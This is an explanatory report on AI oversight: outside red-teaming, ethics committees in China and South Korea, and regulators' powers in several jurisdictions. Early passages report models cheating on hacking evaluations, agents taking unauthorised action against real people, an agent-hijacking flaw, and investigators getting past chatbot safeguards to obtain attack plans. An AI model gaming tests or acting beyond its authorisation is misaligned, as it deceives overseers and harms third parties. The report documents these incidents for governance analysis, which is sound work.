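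The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The company has an interest in presenting the episode favourably, but its account includes specific flaws and fixes. Volunteers who spend an afternoon testing a system through a web form would be unlikely to find the same flaws.

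AISI's tests can also show what a model is capable of. On 1 December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still useful to a government that has to plan for stolen models or failed safeguards.

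Such testing also has problems. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes scores harder to trust. Later that year it disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed its testing security.

### Who grants access, and who must repair

In each of these cases the developer chose to open its system to the testers:

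| Testing | Basis for access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot, 2024 | Five organisations submitted seven applications | NIST published scores without naming the applications |
| Arlington, 2024 | Four companies applied to have their products attacked | No official report |
| Singapore, 2024 | Agreements with the model developers | IMDA published its findings and began work on benchmarks |
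| AISI and OpenAI, 2025 | Voluntary agreement | OpenAI repaired faults and AISI retested |

The figures in the first row come from *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. An agreement between NIST and the participants covered the transfer of software, login details and data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangement with the two institutes as also voluntary, although it has grown from occasional consultation into continuing access. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for the American government's tests of models' hacking abilities, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies need not take part.

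When testing requires consent, a company that expects embarrassing results can decline. Testers can avoid this problem with models that anyone may download and, to some extent, with products on public sale. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

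None of these arrangements obliges a developer to repair what the testers find. NIST and AISI are not regulators, though a new regulator has been proposed in the UK. IMDA has regulatory powers, but it ran its exercises as partnerships. A duty to repair has to come from another law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the providers it covers to mitigate a systemic risk no matter who discovered it. If volunteers found the fault in the hospital's software tomorrow, the Act's high-risk rules would not require the vendor to fix it before December 2027.

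### Objections to public exercises

Volunteers do not represent the public. ARIA's online round was open to every adult resident, but the people who enrolled presumably had spare time and enjoyed looking for flaws in software. The group in Singapore averaged six people per country, which is very few for countries as large as India or Indonesia. IMDA calls its findings indicative and suggests further research with more experts.

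This objection matters less when the aim is to find faults, because one patient whom the software plainly ranks too low proves that the fault exists, whoever typed in the symptoms. It is much stronger when an organiser uses the results to state how common faults are, how biased a model is, or which group it treats worst.

Critics can also point out that the attacks are shallow. In Singapore, testers had half a day and at most three prompts per attempt. The usual reply is that simple attacks are the ones to worry about, and Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. The Khmer example supports this. But some faults don't depend on clever prompts. The hospital's fault appears only when someone compares many pairs of patients, so a contest that scores one reply at a time would probably miss it. To catch it, organisers would need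 different rules, and doctors to decide the correct ranking of each invented patient.

A third complaint is that these events advertise their sponsors. A company can announce that hundreds of people attacked its model without saying what they found, and a security firm that runs a contest also attracts customers. Codenames and independent annotators make the scoring fairer, but they don't ensure that the results are published. The Arlington exercise suggests that organisers and companies should agree in writing, before testing starts, on what they will publish and when.

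### Legal risk to independent testers

People who test a model outside an organised event usually lack the company's permission, and they look like attackers to its monitoring software. OpenAI expects its monitoring to flag and eventually ban anyone who develops attacks on its biological safeguards. It switched off the banning system for AISI, but a university researcher who ran the same tests from an ordinary account could lose the account halfway through. The researcher might also be sued for breaking the terms of use, or prosecuted under computer-misuse laws if the test reached other people's computers.

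One common proposal is a "safe harbour", in which a company promises in advance not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued for one in 2024, and Kennedy and colleagues cite them among the calls for more outside testing. But a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Software companies have long dealt with this through rules on disclosing security flaws, which require testers to stop once they have shown the fault, leave other people's data alone and tell the company before the public. In 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such rules could work for AI safeguards.

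A company's promise binds only that company. If a tester exposed patient records while probing the ranking software, the hospital could sue and a prosecutor could bring charges even if the vendor kept its word. Only legislation could protect testers against those risks.

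## Ethics committees inside organisations

Red-teaming requires a system to test, so it usually happens after a company has spent much of the money on building one. An ethics committee can review the plan first and ask whether to build the system at all. China requires many organisations that develop AI to have such a committee and to get approval for ethically risky projects. South Korea lets each organisation decide whether to have one, and the EU's AI Act does not call for them. In every country, committee members judge the plans of the organisation that appointed them, which makes their independence doubtful.

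### What sets the committee apart

Hospitals and universities already have research ethics boards, but their work differs from that of an AI ethics committee. A research board protects the people in a study by checking that they have agreed to take part, that the risks to them are reasonable and that the researchers handle their data properly. Under American federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A board that reviewed the development of the hospital's ranking software could ask how the company obtained the old patient records. Harm to patients whom the finished product ranks too low would fall outside the board's task, but would be a central concern of an AI ethics committee.

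One proposal in South Korea would amend the country's bioethics law so that a hospital's existing research board could also serve as its AI ethics committee. The hospital would not need two committees to review the same software, but the board's members would have to get used to considering people who never took part in a study.

An ethics committee may advise against a project even if it is legal, whereas a compliance department checks individual products against existing rules. The committee may also ask for an impact assessment, such as the one South Korea's Article 35 encourages, and decide that it is unconvincing. National advisory bodies, such as China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, do not approve individual companies' products.

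### Who must have a committee in China

China's Trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (2026) are the most detailed legal rules on these committees. Ten government departments issued the measures on 20 March 2026, effective the same day, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them two weeks later. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), calls the measures a "guideline", but they impose duties and refer to penalties.

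The 2026 AI Measures build on the broader *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Since December 2023, these have covered all kinds of ethically risky research, from animal experiments to brain implants. The law firm Han Kun (2023) described the rules that preceded them as mostly broad guidance with few practical provisions. The 2026 Measures adopt the 2023 rules on membership and follow-up, and the 2023 rules also apply to anything the 2026 Measures don't cover, so a company has to read both.

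The AI Measures apply to research, development and similar activities in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. In the hospital example, the company that builds the ranking software clearly falls within the Measures. A hospital that buys the finished product probably does not, although one that supplied patient records and helped test the software would be taking part in its development.

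It is less clear whether every developer needs its own committee. The August 2025 draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, would have imposed the duty only on organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", so a company could have pleaded a lack of staff or money. Article 9 of the final version omits this phrase and requires universities, research institutes, medical institutions, companies and others that carry out AI activities to set up a committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures.

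That reference brings in a different condition. Under Article 4, an organisation that works in a field such as medicine or AI must have a committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. Other organisations that need ethics reviews may set one up if it suits their situation. Neither set of Measures defines "sensitive". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial translation, interprets the new rules as requiring a committee at every university, research institution and company that develops AI, but the wording does not go that far. The more cautious reading is that an organisation can no longer go without a committee because it lacks resources, but may still do so if its research is not ethically sensitive.

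The head of any project within the scope of the Measures must apply for ethics review to the organisation's own committee or, if there is no committee or the committee is not up to the task, to an outside service centre. Researchers who work for no organisation must also use a centre. The duty to have a project reviewed is therefore wider than the duty to have a committee, and it is the relevant duty for a start-up with twelve employees.

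Provincial authorities and ministries may establish these centres at suitable institutions, with full-time staff who can review projects, train people and give advice. The centres may also carry out the second reviews that some projects need. The final Measures prohibit a centre from doing both the first and second reviews of the same project, a safeguard that the draft lacked.

Each committee needs at least seven members, who serve terms of up to five years and may be reappointed. They must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people of different genders and people from other organisations. In ethnic minority areas, some members must know local conditions. Meetings require five members to attend, a figure that SESEC's English summary, *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, mistakenly gives as the typical minimum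 committee size. The organisation must provide staff, an office and money, and take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently.

### From application to decision

The head of the project submits three things:

- a plan that covers the purpose, the people and institutions involved, the funding, the algorithms, the sources of data, the test methods, the intended product, and the fields and groups it is meant for
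- an assessment of the ethical risks, with measures to monitor and prevent them and a plan for emergencies
- a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity

The draft would have required the second document to cover risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final text mentions only the technology's expected application. A company can therefore describe how nurses should use the ranking and leave out what happens when someone learns which words move a patient up the list. The committee may still ask about this, but the paperwork does not prompt it to.

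The committee then considers six matters. The right-hand column applies each of them to the hospital's software:

| Criterion | What the committee considers | A question about the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Will it shorten dangerous waits or mainly save on staff? |
| Fairness | How the developers chose training data, and how they prevent bias | Who seldom appears in the old records? |
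| Control | Robustness in extreme conditions, users' power to intervene, monitoring | Can a nurse overrule the list after a motorway pile-up? |
| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks, and explainability | Can the nurse see why a patient is ninth? |
| Traceability | Logs covering data, algorithms and models, and staff qualifications | Could an investigator reconstruct last Tuesday's ranking? |
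| Privacy | Protection of private data from collection to use | What did the hospital remove from the records before sharing them? |

The final version is stronger on privacy, for which the draft had no separate criterion, but arguably weaker on fairness. The draft called for measures to make data more complete and diverse, which directly addresses the fault in the hospital's software. The final criterion is whether the standards for selecting training data are reasonable, and a developer who used every available record might think they were. Both versions also mention "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs links to software that manages ride-hailing and food-delivery workers.

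None of the six criteria has a numerical threshold, so two committees may reach opposite decisions on the same plan without either breaking a rule. By contrast, an assessor can fail a Chinese public chatbot for scoring 89%.

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application, or longer in complicated cases, to approve the project, require changes and a fresh review, or refuse. The unofficial translation calls the second option "approval after modification", but under the Chinese text the committee must review the revised plan. The 2023 Measures also allowed approval with modifications, which may still be possible because the new list ends with a word that means "and so on". At least two-thirds of the members present must support a decision. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to object, and if the reasons are good, the same committee decides again within seven working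 days.

### The ranking software before a committee

Suppose a Chinese company is developing the ranking software from the records of three large city hospitals. An error could be fatal, so the company would struggle to argue that the research is not sensitive, and it has set up a seven-member ethics committee. The project's risks are plainly greater than those of everyday life, so the committee has to meet and cannot use the simplified procedure, in which as few as two members decide.

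One of the five members present, an emergency physician from another hospital, asks how the developers chose the records. The project head answers that they used every visit over ten years. The physician objects that people who avoid doctors have short files, and that the software may take a short file as a sign of good health. A decision needs two-thirds of the members present, so four must agree. Four vote to send the plan back. They want the developers to compare invented patients who have the same symptoms but different histories, and to let nurses move anyone up the list. The company revises the plan, and the committee approves it in July.

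The result depended on one member, the physician. An application must describe where the data come from but need not state who is missing from them. If the physician had been ill that day, a lawyer, an ethicist and three software engineers might have passed the same plan in good faith. The committee also asked for a test that amounts to a small red-teaming exercise, which shows how ethics review and red-teaming can complement each other, although the Measures do not require the committee to ask for one.

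After approval, the project head must report changes in the risks, and the committee must review the project again, normally within 12 months. It can suspend or end the project. It is unclear how long this follow-up lasts, because the rules concern approved "activities". The company could say that its activity ended when it delivered the software, and the committee's oversight would then end at about the time the hospital began to rank patients.

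### When the state chooses a second panel

Some projects need a further review by experts whom a provincial authority or a ministry selects. The annex to the Measures, in Geopolitechs' translation, lists the development of three kinds of system:

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness
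- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

All three were already on the 2023 list, alongside four kinds of biological and medical research.

The ranking software might belong to the third group, depending on what "highly autonomous" means, which the Measures do not define. The company can argue that a person remains in charge if a nurse reads the list and then decides, but that argument is much weaker if the software assigns patients to queues. South Korea's ministry makes a similar distinction when it decides whether medical AI is high-impact, so a nurse's nominal power to overrule a list could spare a company extra scrutiny in both countries.

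If the project is on the list, the company applies for the second review after its own committee has approved the plan. Most organisations apply to the province, while central state enterprises and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry. The panel has at least five experts in the field, as well as experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Panel members must declare any direct interest in the project, and members of the first committee may not take part. The panel examines whether the first opinion complied with the law and assessed the risks properly, and it can question both the committee and the developers. Two-thirds of all panel members must back the result. The company normally receives the panel's opinion within 30 days, and its own committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion. After that, the committee must normally repeat its follow-up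 at least every six months.

Systems that can sway public opinion may avoid the second panel. A project can skip it if another procedure already checks ethical compliance, such as the filing of generative AI services or recommendation algorithms. This prevents duplicate work, but it may leave much of the review of public chatbots to the cyberspace authorities. Ethics review also has a political purpose, like the chatbot tests. According to the introduction to CSET's translation of the draft, the committees are meant in part to confirm that technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A panel chosen by the state may be a poor judge of harms the state causes, even if it is independent of the company.

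In a public emergency, a committee or centre should generally finish its review within 72 hours. If the project also needs review by the expert panel, the first stage should take no more than 36 hours. These limits and the 12-month and six-month follow-up intervals are unchanged from the draft. Under the 2023 Measures, nobody may use an emergency as an excuse to avoid a review or lower its standards, but a committee with only 36 hours will probably ask fewer questions.

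### Enforcement so far

The AI Measures refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress instead of setting their own fines. The draft named only the law on scientific and technological progress. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2023 rules allow punishment for starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents, or obstructing a review. Committee members can also be penalised for abusing their position or neglecting their duties.

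Officials are still working out how to apply the AI rules. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Organisations have to register their committees and report on their work to the government each year by 31 March. They do not have to publish individual decisions, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often committees refuse projects.

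### South Korea's optional committees

Article 28 of the Framework Act takes a much lighter approach. It allows AI business operators, and universities and research institutes whose staff develop AI, to set up "private autonomous ethics committees". The government can add other bodies by decree. Under the ministry's reading, a hospital that only uses AI is not an operator, so it falls outside the first two groups unless its own staff develop AI. It can still set up a committee.

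The article lets the committees check whether the organisation follows the national ethics principles, look into safety and possible human rights violations, and examine how projects are run and what results they have. They may also train staff and write guidelines for particular fields. The organisation decides how to form and run its committee, but the members may not all be of one gender, and they must include someone able to judge social and ethical questions and someone who does not work for the organisation. The ministry may issue model guidelines to make the committees fair and neutral.

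DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes this statutory article as a legal basis for private-sector ethics committees, though companies could already form them without one. The provision adds a public description of a respectable committee, which employees or journalists can compare with a company's own. It does not require organisations to have a committee, and those that have one may ignore it.

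The principles that these committees are meant to apply appeared later than planned. MLex reported that the ministry hoped to adopt them by June 2026, to replace guidelines in use since late 2020. The final text, *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), is dated 21 August, and the government announced it on 24 August. It is based on Article 27 of the Framework Act and sets out three values: human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. Seven principles follow from these: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The text states that it is not legally binding.

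The principles apply more widely than the binding parts of the Framework Act. They address everyone involved with AI, including organisations that use it in their work, and define affected persons broadly. The hospital should check the software's results and should not shift its responsibility onto the software. If something goes wrong, those involved should establish who is responsible and ensure that injured people receive real redress.

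The notes to the text also come close to describing the hospital's fault. According to the notes, a system may make errors that disadvantage a group when the data do not adequately reflect that group's experience and circumstances, and developers should look for and correct bias in data, algorithms and results. A committee that took this seriously would ask much the same question as the physician in the Chinese example. But the notes also state that nobody should interpret them as creating new duties.

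The principles can also conflict, and the government has deliberately not ranked them. To find out who is underrepresented in the old records, the company may need to know patients' income, disability or migration history. Collecting this information would serve fairness but reduce patients' privacy. Under the principles, those concerned should discuss the particular case and find a balance. This is reasonable advice for an open-minded committee, but it gives little help when management has already decided, since almost any outcome can be called a balance.

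Experts doubted that the principles would change much. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who pointed out that nobody faces sanctions for not following the principles and wanted industries to write more concrete codes of conduct. An industry official told Lee that companies had to do most of what the principles cover anyway. The government plans worked cases and checklists for particular sectors. A checklist could help a small company that has never thought about missing patients, but it may also tempt a committee to consider nothing beyond the list.

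Some Korean companies had committees before the Act took effect. The internet company Kakao set up a technology ethics committee for its group in 2022. Its rival Naver introduced a consultation procedure in which product teams discuss ethical questions with specialists during development. This resembles a committee's work but gives no separate body the power to refuse. Article 28 does not require committees to be registered, so there is no official count of them. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), management usually leads on AI in Korean companies, while the board oversees uses that create serious business or legal risks. In financial companies, existing risk and audit committees may also have a role.

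The two countries' rules differ on most of the points that determine whether a committee can stop a project:

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Required where AI research is ethically sensitive | Optional |
| Size | At least seven members | The organisation decides |
| Outside members | Required, number not fixed | Required if there is a committee |
| Effect of a refusal | Going ahead anyway is a violation | None in law |
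| Second panel | Chosen by the state, for listed projects | None |
| Registration and yearly report | Required | Not required |

### The argument that in-house committees cannot be independent

Critics of these committees do not have to assume that the members are dishonest. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The organisation chooses the members, and it can replace them or close the committee.
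2. The organisation pays for the committee's work and largely controls what its members see.
3. The organisation can go ahead against the committee's advice.
4. The organisation gains from some of the projects that the committee ought to stop.

If all four conditions hold, a committee that keeps objecting to profitable projects risks losing its members, its information or its influence. Members who want to remain useful have a reason to save their objections for a few cases, and management can appoint people who rarely object. The committee may still improve many small things, but it is least likely to succeed when the organisation has the most to gain.

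In 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one of the members, and Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it. The case shows how easily Google could end the council. It does not show a company silencing its critics, because the objections came from staff rather than from managers who feared the council's advice.

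In 2016 DeepMind, a Google company, appointed independent reviewers to examine its health business, which worked with British hospitals. The reviewers published yearly reports. In 2018 the health business, which had agreed to listen to them, moved into Google itself, and this reorganisation ended the panel without anyone having to dismiss the reviewers for an awkward finding.

The case of Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, supports the third premise more clearly. In 2022 its AI ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board's formal advice had failed, and its members had more effect by resigning publicly. But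 Axon had followed the same board's advice in 2019, when it agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras. A fair account of in-house committees has to include such decisions, which attract much less attention than resignations.

Research ethics boards have a longer record, which bears on the second and fourth premises. In a 2006 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at American academic institutions and found that 36% had had at least one financial relationship with industry in the previous year. Most respondents did not believe that such ties had improperly influenced their colleagues' decisions. The survey did not measure the quality of those decisions, so they may have been right.

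The American Government Accountability Office ran a more direct test. In 2009 it reported that its investigators had invented a company and a surgical gel and asked three boards to approve a trial on people. Two refused. The third, a commercial board that reviewed studies for a fee, approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test shows that an applicant who can choose its reviewer may need only one lenient board. The same risk applies to China's service centres if companies can choose among them. University boards and AI committees also do different work, so none of this evidence transfers exactly.

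### What could make them more independent

Giving a committee's decision legal force addresses the third premise. In China, a company that starts a project without approval commits a violation, as does a manager who obstructs the review. These rules apply regardless of the company's goodwill, but someone has to notice the violation. Employees and outsiders may complain to the organisation or to the authorities. The organisation normally investigates first, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its head is under suspicion. In South Korea, all four premises can hold at once unless an organisation chooses to bind itself.

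Outside members help because their salaries and careers depend less on the company. Both countries call for them, but one outsider among seven members would seem to satisfy either text, and the company chooses that person. Outsiders also know less about the product. A physician from another hospital, for example, can recognise a gap in the records only if the project team describes them honestly. Rules that set a minimum share of outsiders and let them question employees without a manager present would do more than a requirement merely to include outsiders.

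Registration makes it harder for a company to pretend it has an ethics committee. An official can look up who sits on it, what its charter says and whether it has filed its yearly report, and can notice if a member leaves after a dispute. But registration proves only that someone completed the forms. In a 2009 investigation, the Government Accountability Office registered a research ethics board that did not exist.

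China's second panel addresses the problem more seriously, because neither the company nor its committee appoints the experts. It weakens the first two premises and largely removes the committee's power to approve a project without proper scrutiny. However, the panel reviews only three kinds of system, and it mostly starts from the first committee's opinion and the company's own documents. If these leave out the missing patients, even a panel of five eminent professors could overlook them as easily as the committee did.

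Defenders of in-house committees also point to their early access to plans, which outsiders rarely get. While ranking software for hospitals is still only a plan, changing its training data takes a few weeks. After the company has sold it to forty hospitals, the same change means retraining the model and persuading every customer to install the new version. Companies are more willing to show unfinished plans to a body they trust to keep trade secrets, so a less independent committee may see more. This argument is plausible, but it is based on how organisations tend to behave, not on a trial comparing projects with and without a committee.

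Early access works best if refusals to follow the committee's advice are recorded outside the organisation. Whenever a company overrode its committee, it could be required to send written reasons to the authority that supervises its products. Managers could still disagree with the committee, and sometimes they would be right. But a member who had warned about the missing patients would no longer have to resign to be heard, and if a patient later came to harm, the authority would already have the warning on file.

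## What state supervisors can do

A warning helps patients only if the authority that receives it can act on it. State supervision consists of seven powers: to classify a system, register it, approve it before sale, demand documents, inspect, order a change or withdrawal, and fine. Few authorities have all of them. South Korea's ministry can investigate and give orders, but it doesn't approve high-impact AI in advance. EU authorities can impose far larger fines than South Korea's, but providers certify most high-risk systems themselves. Vietnam requires companies to notify the state before launch. California relies on disclosure. In June 2026, the US federal government used export controls to force two AI models off the market.

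### The seven powers

Classification comes first because the other powers often depend on it. If the hospital's ranking software does not count as high-risk, officials may have no grounds to ask about it. Officials learn from registration that the product exists and who sells it, so if one hospital complains, they can find the other thirty-nine that use it. Prior approval is the only power that can stop a faulty product before it reaches any patient. Demanding documents and carrying out inspections help officials establish what went wrong. They can order the company to change or withdraw the software. A fine leads to a change only if the company decides that changing the software is cheaper.

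| Power | South Korea, high-impact AI | EU, high-risk AI | Vietnam, high-risk AI | California, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Company decides, ministry confirms on request | Provider decides, authority can overrule | Provider decides, ministry advises | Computation and revenue decide |
| Register | No | EU database | Notice to the ministry | No |
| Approve beforehand | No | Usually the provider's own assessment | Outside certificate for listed systems | No |
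| Demand documents | On suspicion of a breach | Yes | Yes | Set reports only |
| Inspect | On suspicion of a breach | Yes | Periodically | No |
| Order a change or withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine | Up to 30 million won | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | Amounts set by decree | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts |

The table covers only the AI laws. A medicines agency, a data-protection authority or a court may have further powers over the same product.

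### South Korea: investigation after a suspicion

Article 33 of the Framework Act leaves classification to the company. Before offering an AI product, the company must check whether the product is high-impact, and if unsure may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm. The minister can set up an expert committee to advise on these requests. A company can therefore get an official answer before launch, but it can also decide for itself that the product is not high-impact, for example because a nurse makes the final decision, and start selling without asking.

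The ministry may investigate suspected breaches of three sets of duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum: those on labelling AI-generated content, on the safety of the largest systems, and on high-impact AI. A wrong answer under Article 33 is not on the list. Officials who disagreed with the vendor's memo would have to treat the software as high-impact themselves and look for a breach of Article 34, which sets out what operators of such systems must have in place. In Park's translation, the main items are:

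- a risk-management plan
- a plan for explaining the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as is technically feasible
- a plan for protecting users
- human management and oversight
- documents that can verify these measures

The minister publishes the details of each measure but only "may recommend" that operators follow them. An official can easily object if a vendor has no risk-management plan. But if the vendor has a four-page plan that never mentions patients with short medical records, the official would have to argue that the plan falls short of the general duty.

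Article 40 gives the ministry powers to inspect, demand data and issue orders, which may require a correction or, as DLA Piper notes, a suspension. The article was contentious from the start. Asia Economy, a South Korean newspaper, reported in November 2024 that the ministry had added it to the bill at a single subcommittee meeting. The following spring, the paper's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* described industry fears that one investigation could cripple a start-up, and the government said it might soften the clause by decree.

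Article 43 attaches fines to only some of the Act's duties. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to give users advance notice that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A company that never writes a risk-management plan therefore faces no fine for the omission itself. The ministry must first suspect the breach, investigate it and issue a corrective order, and the company can be fined only if it then disobeys that order.

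The duty to appoint a local representative makes orders more effective, because someone in the country has to answer them. It applies to foreign operators that pass any of several thresholds, including total yearly turnover of 1 trillion won, AI turnover of 10 billion won, or an average of one million users in South Korea in the last quarter of the year. The representative submits safety results to the ministry and handles requests for confirmation.

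The ministry also depends on people outside the company to report problems. Kang Ji-won's example of the bank with in-house loan software points to a weakness in this reliance. As 김 reported, a bank that considers itself outside the Act may also conclude that it doesn't have to tell applicants about the AI. An applicant who doesn't know software produced the score has no reason to complain about the software. The same would be true of a patient who waited four hours and assumed a nurse had set the order.

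Park raises a different concern, about the supervisor itself. The part of the ministry that handles AI descends from a telecommunications regulator, and Park argues that it chose a broad AI law partly to extend its authority over a new industry. The ministry also has to promote that industry, and the Act contains more provisions on promotion than on regulation. Park chaired a group that drafted amendments to the Act, and is therefore a participant in the dispute. But whatever the ministry's motives were, the conflict between promoting and regulating AI is visible in the Act, and officials who have to report on the growth of Korean AI may hesitate to suspend a Korean product.

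### The EU: strong powers, mostly after sale

The EU divides supervision between EU bodies and national authorities. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already checks toys and machinery, supervise most high-risk systems. The 2026 Omnibus law gave the AI Office supervision of many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises AI that EU institutions use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

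The Commission makes the final decision on how the most advanced models are classified. A provider must notify it within two weeks of a model passing the computing threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model that worries them.

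The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and access the model's source code to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the providers' duties (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, ZDNet Korea).

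In the EU, the provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. It can claim an exception for a system on the Annex III list if, for example, the software only performs a preparatory task for a human decision, but not if the system profiles people. The vendor of the ranking software might claim this exception because the nurse decides, but software that scores each patient's health from personal records almost certainly profiles people. The nurse's power to overrule the ranking may take the product out of South Korea's high-impact category, but it would probably make no difference in the EU.

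The next step is a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out alone for most Annex III uses. It checks its own quality-management system and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms with EU rules. No official needs to see the product first. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, mainly examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. As a triage tool on the Annex III list, the ranking software would need only the vendor's own assessment, but if it is also a medical device above the lowest risk class, a notified body has to examine it.

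National authorities' main powers apply once the product is on sale. They can obtain the technical documents, the training and testing data and, in some cases, the source code. An authority that finds a breach can set a deadline, normally no more than 15 working days, for the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It can also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. That power would matter in the hospital example, because the vendor could have completed every required document and still be selling software that ranks some patients too low.

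Future of Privacy Forum's table lists maximum fines of €7.5 million or 1% of global turnover for giving authorities incorrect information, €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices such as social scoring. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and small ones the lower. For breaching the high-risk duties, a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

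### Vietnam: notice before launch

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law, Law 134/2025, on 10 December 2025. As Park notes, it replaced AI provisions that the Assembly had adopted six months earlier in a law on the digital technology industry. The AI law has three levels of risk. High-risk systems may seriously harm life, health, people's rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems may mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk.

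Here too, the provider classifies its own system before anyone uses it. A provider that cannot decide can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance. Unlike in South Korea, the provider of a medium-risk or high-risk system must keep a file that supports the classification and notify the ministry of the result through an online portal. The ministry therefore has a list of these systems before it receives any complaints, although the list won't include those that providers have wrongly classified as low-risk.

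High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes. The prime minister decides which systems need a certificate from a recognised outside body. For the rest, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Whether the hospital's software gets an independent check would depend on a list that the government can lengthen or shorten without the National Assembly's approval. This lets officials respond quickly to a new danger, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby for their systems to be removed from the list.

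Vietnam supervises riskier AI systems more closely. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever they see signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports and samples, and check low-risk ones mainly after an incident or complaint. After a serious incident, they can demand that a company suspend, withdraw or reassess its system. On paper, these powers are the most complete in the table, but using them requires inspectors who can judge a model's training data, which the law cannot provide by itself.

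### California: supervision through disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments.

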